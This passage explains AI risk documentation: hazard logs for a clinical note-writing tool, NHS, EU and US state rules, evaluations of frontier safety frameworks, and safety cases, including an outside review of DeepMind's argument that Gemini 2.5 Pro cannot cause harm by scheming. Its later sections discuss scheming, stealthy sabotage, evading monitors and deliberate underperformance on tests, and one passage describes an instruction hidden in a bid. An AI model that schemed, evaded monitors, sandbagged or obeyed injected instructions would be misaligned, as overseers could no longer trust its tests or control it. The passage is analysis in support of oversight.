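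The warning lowers only the likelihood, so both ratings have the same severity. In the four drafts without a warning, the allergy was missing from the patient's record as well, so the software had nothing to compare.

The evidence for the lower likelihood is weaker than it appears. The tool left the allergy out of 5% of the drafts. If doctors act on every warning, 1% of finished notes will still lack it, and this rises to 3% if they dismiss half the warnings. The vendor tested whether the warning appears but not how doctors respond to it, so it cannot tell which figure is more accurate. A careful reader can notice this gap because the entry lists the evidence next to the rating.

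The initial rating can also mislead. Pharmacists often ask about allergies before they hand over a drug, and the vendor has to decide whether to count that check in the initial rating. The hazard log template of England's National Health Service (NHS) has columns for "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls", but Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) reports that people interpret both terms in many different ways. Safehand, a training company, says the question comes up on every one of the 25 or more courses it runs each year. A vendor that ignores the pharmacist's check starts from a higher rating and can then claim a bigger improvement from the same allergy warning, so a buyer learns little by comparing how far two vendors say they have reduced a risk.

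### Traceability

The codes H-07, M-12 and T-31 make the entry *traceable*, meaning anyone can follow a risk to its mitigation and the mitigation to a test result. The links are just as useful in reverse. If doctors complain about constant warnings and a developer proposes switching off M-12, the developer can trace it back to H-07, see which harm the warning prevents and ask the owner before making the change.

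Links also show when evidence is out of date. The vendor ran T-31 on version 2.6, so if version 3.0 contains a new model, no test supports the residual rating until somebody repeats T-31. Similarly, the tests that reassured the engineers at Moerdijk used an older composition of the catalyst. A log that linked the tests to that composition would have given somebody a reason to run them again.

A short program can search a log for hazards without a mitigation, mitigations without a test, and tests older than the current software. These checks cover only hazards already in the log, so they would miss the garbling of consultations held through an interpreter, which the vendor never listed.

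### Medical devices and England's NHS

The rules on such records differ in who has to keep them, which risks they cover and who can read them.

| Rules | Who keeps the record | Risks covered | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (medical devices) | The manufacturer | Harm to people, property or the environment | Regulators and the bodies that certify devices |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England's NHS) | The manufacturer and the care organisation, separately | Harm to patients | The manufacturer's documents go to the care organisation |
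| EU AI Act, Article 11 | The provider of a high-risk system | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | National authorities, on request |
| SB 53 (California) and the RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of the most capable models | Catastrophes | The public, apart from redacted passages |

In ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, the *risk management file* is all the records and other documents that this work produces. For every identified hazard, the manufacturer must be able to trace the analysis, the evaluation, the mitigation and its verification, and the judgement on the residual risk, much as in the allergy entry. In the step called "completeness of risk control", the manufacturer checks only that it has dealt with the risks from every hazardous situation it has identified, so the vendor could pass this check without having heard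 of the interpreters.

The NHS has two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other organisations that use them. Both groups must assess the risks and appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a manufacturer must supply a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, which contains the argument, based on the log, that the system is safe enough. The log must show the history of "each identified hazard" from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps.

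The split makes sense for the allergy warning. The vendor can test whether the warning appears, but the hospital can more easily find out how often its own doctors dismiss it. The hospital also knows how many of its patients need an interpreter. A hospital that only copies the vendor's log into its own file leaves this information out.

Both standards are older than the technology; the current versions, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists "ambient voice technologies", the NHS term for tools like the note-writer, among those whose risks the standards do not adequately address. NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. Every group wanted to keep the standards mandatory and named AI governance as a gap. Participants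 also thought current compliance checks were too weak. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

The standards are less legally binding than the word "mandatory" suggests. According to the review, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which leaves some room to depart from them. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* is less exact and tells developers that the work is "legally required". Amendments that came into force in July 2025 and February 2026 created a duty to comply and made it possible to extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

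### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep that documentation up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include a description of the system and how the provider built it, test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, the foreseeable sources of risk, a description of the risk management system under Article 9, and the plan for monitoring after release. The annex does not prescribe a hazard log or any other format.

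Standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. The standard on quality management, EN 18286, was ready in time and has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

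The standard on risk management, EN 18228, is late. The standards bodies sent out a draft for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took comments until 11 November. For now, providers can read the draft to see what the standard may require, but following it gives them no legal presumption.

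The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from the medical standard ISO 14971. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels, so it will not fill the gap that Teichmann found in the Act. It defines harm more broadly than ISO 14971 does, including any interference with a fundamental right, even if the person is no worse off. If a receptionist could open a recording of a neighbour's consultation, the vendor would have to count that as a harm in its analysis, even if the neighbour never learned of it.

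The definition of *verification* matters more. The draft follows a general quality standard in defining it as confirmation by objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The evidence can be a test, an inspection, a calculation or a review of documents. A vendor might therefore mark M-12 as verified because a colleague had read the design and found the allergy comparison in it. ISO 14971 rules this out for medical devices by requiring manufacturers to verify both that a measure is in place and that it works.

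Even a real test's result depends on how the vendor words the requirement. The software passed T-31 with 16 warnings out of 16 if M-12 must "warn the doctor when the patient's record lists the allergy", but it scored 16 out of 20 if M-12 must "warn the doctor when the note omits an allergy". The word "verified" could appear in the log either way, so a reviewer needs to see the requirement and the result together.

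### Public frameworks in California and New York

Developers of the most capable models publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which describe how a company intends to assess and reduce the most serious risks from its models. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

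Two American states have passed laws that require large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Under the text of the New York amendments (New York State Senate), the requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

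California and New York word the requirement slightly differently. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" matters such as capability thresholds and mitigations, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's list has ten items, including the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's internal use.

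Both laws cover only *catastrophic risk*, defined as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. A missed allergy that harms one patient at a time is not covered, however many hospitals use the tool. Because the risk must be foreseeable, a developer can satisfy every item on New York's list without describing any search for new kinds of danger.

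In New York, a company that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties give the framework legal force, but they also reward vague drafting, because a company that promises little can easily comply. The Act makes it harder to weaken a framework unnoticed, since a company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

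New York also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can meet this requirement with a *model card* or *system card*, which many developers already release to describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

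A system card covers one model at one time, so it can include results, whereas a framework mostly describes what the developer intends to do. However, the New York law requires only summaries, so a reader may be unable to trace a safeguard to the test behind it. The law also does not require developers to report everyday errors. A hospital that looks up the model inside its note-writing tool should find how the developer assessed the risk of weapons assistance, but it may find nothing on how often the model omits a fact from a medical summary.

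### What twelve frameworks contain

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

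Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. The team published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on every criterion from its competitors would score 54%. For many criteria, another company has already written something better, so the difficulty of the subject is not the only reason for low scores.

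The individual criteria are more informative than the totals, which depend on the weights SaferAI chose. Many of the criteria correspond to fields in the allergy entry.

| Field in the allergy entry | What the twelve frameworks contained |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Nine companies monitored two to four kinds of risk; none scored above 10% on finding unknown ones |
| Cause | Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways |
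| Initial rating | No company published severity and probability scores for its risk scenarios |
| Mitigation | Scores for safeguards against misuse ran from 10% to 40% |
| Verification evidence | No company scored above 25% on proof that those safeguards were sufficient |
| Residual rating | No company scored above 50% on showing that its safeguards would keep risk within its stated limits |
| Owner | The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%; Anthropic scored 75% |
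| Review date | Seven companies scored 10% or less on how often they would test; Anthropic scored 100% |

The gap in the residual rating starts with the acceptance criterion. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not specify what probability of such harm it would accept. Risk combines probability with severity, so the criterion is incomplete. None of the companies committed to a measurable target for safeguards either, such as a success rate below 1% for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

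Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal unknown risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering kinds of risk that were not yet on its list.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, not practice, so a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but they gave no credit for work that a company's framework leaves out, because the company may since have stopped it. The low scores on unknown risks are therefore good evidence that the companies had promised almost nothing, but weak evidence about whether anyone was looking for such risks.

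A company may also do less than it promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released its model Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria do not measure quality either, so a company could earn a high mark for a clear threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

Scoring also involves judgement, particularly when choosing between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%). The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is now out of date because, in February 2026, the company replaced the version of its framework that the team assessed.

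### The Future of Life Institute's index

A later assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. It uses a wider range of evidence: frameworks, model cards, research papers, test results, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the subjects they knew best. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

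Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Four of the nine companies had no framework of their own: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral.

The institute also records how each framework addresses unknown risks. Google DeepMind commits to keep assessing whether other kinds of severe risk may arise. Meta runs exercises to determine whether models with new capabilities could pose novel risks. Anthropic relies on sources such as research literature, expert advice and monitoring after release, and specifies no measures for finding new kinds of risk before release. xAI designates no process for identifying unknown risks. By comparison, companies that sign the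 EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree that their evaluations should include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours".

Assessments of OpenAI vary greatly with the reader. The institute lists the company's adversarial testing, red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws under the identification of unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI no more than 10% on the same subject, and the company had not updated its framework since April 2025. OpenAI's passage concerns unknown vulnerabilities and emerging threats across its systems. Finding a new security hole is useful, but it is a narrower task than finding a kind of harm that nobody has considered, so the stricter reading seems fairer.

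Both assessments conclude that the frameworks seldom contain measurable thresholds and that independent oversight is weak. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be, because the institute took both its indicators for frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI. The institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It also counts a few things that have little to do with risk management, such as whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

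The index shows how commitments change. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Someone who read only the current frameworks would not know about the earlier pledges.

### What an investigator could learn from the log

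Suppose a patient has a severe reaction to penicillin and an investigator opens the note-writing vendor's log. If the reaction happened because the note omitted the patient's allergy, the log shows that the vendor had considered this hazard, what it did about it, and that a named officer accepted the remaining risk on 3 June 2026. Timestamps matter because without them the vendor could have added the entry after the accident. The log also shows that nobody had tested whether doctors act on the warning. It does not show whether the warning appeared that day, so the investigator also needs the software's own records and the doctor's account.

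If the harm came from a garbled consultation held through an interpreter, the investigator will find no entry for it in the log. The investigator can't tell from the missing entry whether nobody at the vendor thought of interpreters, or whether the team discussed them and decided that such consultations were too rare to matter. The difference is important because somebody should answer for that decision if the team made it.

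An organisation can remove this ambiguity by also recording which risks it considered and left out, and why. AI companies seldom do so in public. One of the institute's reviewers complained of "no discussion of how risks are chosen", and Stelling and colleagues gave only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 more than 10% for explaining what they had excluded. Cohere had the lowest total but did explain its choice. It said it left out radiological and nuclear risks and self-copying models because studies of these dangers were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Since Cohere gave this reason, a critic who knows of a sound study on self-copying models can cite it and ask the company to reconsider.

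## Safety cases: arguing from evidence to a claim of safety

In a *safety case*, engineers argue, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A hazard log does not explain why its entries together support that conclusion. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include it in their frontier safety frameworks.

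### The parts of a safety case

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the allergy warning works". *Evidence* is something a reader can inspect, such as a test report. The *argument* is the reason the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. Authors also state their assumptions, so that a reader who finds one false knows which conclusions to distrust. Here is a small case for the note-writing tool, with invented details.

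| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Version 2.6 is safe enough for this hospital's outpatient clinics, because it causes at most 10 serious medication errors per million consultations |
| Argument | The tool can cause errors only through its hazards, so the top claim holds if claims 1, 2 and 3 are all true |
| **Claim 1** | **The vendor has identified all the hazards** |
| Evidence for claim 1 | Minutes of a hazard study and a comparison with a published catalogue |
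| Claim 2 | The mitigation for each listed hazard works as well as the log states |
| Evidence for claim 2 | Test reports, such as T-31 for the allergy warning |
| Claim 3 | The residual risks of the listed hazards add up to no more than 10 errors per million |
| Evidence for claim 3 | The estimates in the log, which add up to 6 |
| Assumptions | Doctors read each note before signing it, and patients' records are up to date |

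Safety cases often lack an argument linking the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI systems that places evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A reader can see that the model failed some hacking tests, but not why those failures mean it could not help an attacker in some other way.

### The step on which the rest depends

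Claim 1 is in bold because claims 2 and 3 cover only the listed hazards. The tool's total risk is the risk from listed hazards plus the risk from unlisted ones. The test reports and estimates all concern listed hazards, and only claim 1 allows the vendor to treat the risk from unlisted hazards as zero.

Suppose 2% of consultations go through an interpreter, and garbled notes cause a serious medication error in one in every thousand of these. That adds 20 errors per million consultations, for a total of 26, which makes the top claim false even though every test report in the file is still correct.

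The evidence for claim 1 is also weaker than that for the others. A test can show that a warning appears, but meeting minutes show only that competent people looked for hazards. Suokas and Pyy's study of past incidents suggests that such a search can miss many hazards.

A cautious vendor might replace claim 1 with "we searched by two methods and asked the hospital's interpreters". This is easier to prove, but it no longer supports the top claim. The listed hazards account for 6 errors per million, which leaves room for 4 from unlisted hazards, and nothing in the file shows that those cause fewer than 4.

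### Claims that do not need a full list of hazards

Choosing a different top claim may avoid this problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and provides reusable templates, which include the four kinds of claim below. The examples and the last column apply these claims to the note-writing tool.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the author may have missed |
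|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The tool is safe enough for outpatient clinics | A hazard |
| Marginal | The tool's notes are no worse than those doctors type | A respect in which they are worse |
| Constrained | The tool is safe for consultations in English without an interpreter | A way for other consultations to reach it |
| Capability-limited | The tool cannot harm patients, because it cannot issue prescriptions | Another route to the same harm |

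Only the absolute claim needs a full list of hazards, but each of the other claims depends on a full list of something else. Lee and colleagues work through an example of a marginal claim from a government pilot that used AI to assess tenders. Two officials normally score each supplier's bid separately and then settle any differences. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. It received the bid and the scoring rules but no past decisions, since a model trained on past decisions might match the officials' scores merely by imitating those decisions.

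Nobody can say what score a bid deserves, so the case compares the new process with the old one. Its top claim is that the AI-based process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the human one. The team ran both processes on 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of a human and the model 2.8%. The new process therefore did no worse than the human one and stayed under the 5% limit the team had set. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt it.

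These results support only the much narrower claim that the model disagreed with a human about as often as a second human did. The team also measured fairness and the quality of the written justifications, but the published case gives figures only for inconsistency. Consistency can even hide unfairness, since an official and a model that both mark small suppliers down will agree more often.

The numbers are also less conclusive than they look. If each tender counts once, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender, and a 95% confidence interval around 2.8% runs from roughly 1% to 6%. The paper reports 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit but gives no interval. It also treats the 5% limit sometimes as a maximum rate of inconsistency and sometimes as a maximum increase over the human process's rate. Under the second reading, a process with almost 8% inconsistency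 would pass.

The comparison could also miss a hazard that human pairs do not have. A supplier might hide an instruction to the model in the text of its bid, such as "give this bid full marks". The trial could show whether the model would obey such an instruction only if some of the 200 synthetic tenders contained one.

Similar gaps are common in the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed. Studies that made comparative claims often did not establish how safe the older system was or set a numerical threshold, and at most a tenth of all the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release.

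### The UN rules on automated driving

Countries will soon use safety cases to help decide which driverless vehicles to allow on their roads. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation (listed as No. 26 on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), can also work in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

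The January draft required an automated driving system to be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. Manufacturers have to show this in three ways. They must have an audited *safety management system*, meaning company procedures for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life. They must write a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After release, they must monitor and report on their vehicles' performance.

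A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on these three elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while a designated assessor can do so under the Global Technical Regulation.

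Anyone can check whether a car passes a fixed test, such as stopping for a dummy pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour. The test covers only one situation, though, and a manufacturer can tune its software to pass. A safety case has to cover the whole driving task, including situations that no test track reproduces, but approval depends more on an assessor's judgement of an argument that the manufacturer wrote.

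The comparison with a human driver needs its own argument. "Competent and careful" is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. Accident statistics do not separate out careful drivers, so the manufacturer has to estimate how often they crash and persuade the assessor that the estimate is fair. Koopman and Widen's objection also applies, since a vehicle could match a careful driver on total crashes while hitting more pedestrians.

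UN working groups have prepared guidance to make assessments more uniform. The May draft covers the structure of a safety case and the thresholds for reporting incidents but adds no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In January, China's representative welcomed the rules but said more was needed, and described more detailed national rules.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls it a draft and gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. It will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

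### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod Review

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson objects that a manufacturer writing its own safety case knows the conclusion before it starts. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. The vendor of the note-writing tool, for example, would naturally test the allergy warning on the clear English conversations it had in mind when designing the warning. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

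The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. Both the duct and the refuelling equipment had been on the aircraft for many years.

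The Ministry of Defence and the Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called this the best opportunity to find the fire hazard, and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years, and treated the work as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported signing it off.

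The Nimrod case fits Leveson's objection, since the belief that the aircraft was safe affected how hard people looked for hazards. But the review also found other causes, incompetence and poor management, which could ruin a hazard analysis just as easily as bias. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry rejected risk cases. They also object that some AI researchers now recommend using risk cases alongside safety cases, although the inventors of risk cases meant them as a replacement.

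### Defeaters, counter-cases and outside reviewers

Defenders of safety cases accept that authors are biased and try to include challenges to the case in the process. One technique is to record *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a step in the case. A defeater can be a reason to think a claim is false, such as the interpreters' complaints about claim 1, or a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, test T-31 used scripted consultations, and actors may mention an allergy more clearly than patients do.

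The author then has to answer each defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, or estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. The vendor could answer the complaints by testing consultations that involve an interpreter or by excluding those consultations from the top claim. If it excludes them, the hospital has to make sure nobody uses the tool with an interpreter.

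A *counter-case* is a full argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. The author does not have to prove that the system is dangerous, but must connect separate doubts, such as that the tests were scripted, that doctors dismiss warnings and that records are out of date. These doubts may matter more together than they do individually.

Both techniques work better if the critic does not work for the developer, though QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that an outside reviewer can also approve a bad case. A recent review of a Google DeepMind safety case used all three remedies.

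### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.

The argument has two premises. First, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, meaning that it knows what it is and where it is running and can use that knowledge. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, so a critic has to challenge one of them.

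This is a capability-limited claim. If the first premise is true, every form of sabotage requires both abilities, so the argument, unlike a list of hazards, covers even forms that nobody has imagined.

DeepMind supported the first premise mainly by analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. For the second premise, DeepMind gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, on which it generally did poorly.

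### What the outside reviewers found

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case as a team of six. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months across the team. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the team otherwise relied on what the company had published. They followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy.

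The reviewers had trouble establishing what DeepMind's safety case was about. Its text discusses severe harm through scheming, but the top claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers far more. The case does not define severe harm, and another DeepMind paper leaves the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to supply their own, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths in a single incident.

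The boundary of the system was equally unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. The case also does not specify whether the claim covers only the model or also the tools, memory and monitoring software around it. The reviewers described a realistic system as having eleven parts, including the people who set tasks and approve actions. DeepMind's tests covered only one part, the language model.

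DeepMind described three ways a scheming model might do damage, by sabotaging code, research or decisions. It published no hazard log with causes and severity ratings, and gave no reason to think the list was complete. Barrett and colleagues therefore looked for other ways a model could cause harm, and found some that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, an employee testing an AI agent mistakenly gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. In another, a coding agent proposes a change that makes an outage more likely, and a busy reviewer approves it.

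### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers tested the first premise in DeepMind's diagram, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, against two past incidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases a single change got through the normal checks, without anyone needing exceptional stealth, at an organisation where one change could do enormous damage.

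Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts as severe harm by their definition. That one example is enough to refute the claim as DeepMind worded it. But both events were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage. DeepMind could reply that a saboteur has to get a damaging change past colleagues who would stop it if they understood it. That may take some stealth, but the CrowdStrike case makes it doubtful that it takes the skill of the best humans, especially for a model that submits thousands of changes and needs only one to get through review.

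### How much the tests proved

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely they would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a model without stealth would fail a cover-up task 95% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure should make someone who started out undecided 95% confident that the model lacks stealth. But a stealthy model might also fail because it plans badly or misuses its tools. If it would fail 60% of the time, the same result should raise confidence only to about 61%. These figures are invented. The reviewers gave verbal ratings because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

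| Ability | Claim about DeepMind's tests | Claim about real use |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks: moderate support | The model lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment: weak support |
| Situational awareness | The model does not reliably show the behaviour these tasks measure: moderate support | The model lacks basic situational awareness in deployment: weak support |

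The number of tests made the evidence look broader than it was. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on the same insight, that the model could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests, on covering tracks and evading a monitor, meaningfully supported the claim. A third stealth test counted slightly against it, because models swayed people's decisions undetected in 35–56% of cases. DeepMind also could not rule out that the model had recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose.

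The reviewers wrote three counter-cases from this material. They argued that the tests could not establish that an ability was absent, and that DeepMind had assumed rather than shown that human oversight would work. They also argued that tests of a finished model could not justify its release without evidence about the company's procedures, such as who controls updates and whether anyone can veto a release.

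Their list has twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. For example, it had noted that AI agents act faster than people and that companies might save money by weakening oversight. DeepMind did look for weaknesses in its own argument, which counts against the simplest version of Leveson's objection. But it neither resolved these doubts nor estimated the risk they left, and it still concluded that the case would hold in the near future, even though recording a defeater helps only if the conclusion changes when nobody can answer it.

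Some of the criticisms depend on the reviewers' method, Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to create. Several are about departures from its recommended notation. The undefined terms and the CrowdStrike example would be problems under any method.

The most important caveat is that DeepMind may never have meant the case to justify a release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but the company's framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Barrett and colleagues could not determine whether the case was meant to support the release or was only research, and they judged it by the standards for a release decision. They also praised it as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. If the case was only research, the missing hazard log is a minor fault, but then outsiders do not know what argument DeepMind relied on for the release. The case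 has since expired, because DeepMind limited it to close successors of the model within four months.

### Arguments written after the system is finished

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the practice behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case when they start the design, so a hazard they find early can change the design. They then keep the case up to date until they retire the system. Under most proposals for frontier AI, developers would instead write the case when a model is nearly ready for release, using tests of the finished product. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not simply because they do not crash in tests.

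A developer that started its safety case earlier might remove dangerous biology texts from the training data, or reject a design whose reasoning people cannot follow. After training, these choices become expensive, and the company has a strong reason to conclude that the existing model is good enough. The Nimrod safety case was an extreme example of this problem, written three decades after the aircraft entered service. Feakins and colleagues warn that such cases can become "paper safety", documents that only confirm a decision already made.

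Their evidence is a critical reading of published proposals, not a study of company practice, and developers may consider safety earlier than their publications suggest. AI developers also have less to write down at the design stage than aircraft engineers, because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. This limits what an early safety case can prove, but a company can still record which dangers it considered before training and what it did about them.

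The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more radical criticism. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The two positions are closer than they seem, since under both, developers would investigate before they know what they want to conclude.

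### Who has to prove what

Even a well-argued safety case leaves open what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that developers of high-risk AI should bear the burden of proof. A regulator would set the maximum acceptable level for certain risks, and a developer would have to show that its activities keep those risks below that level before proceeding. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

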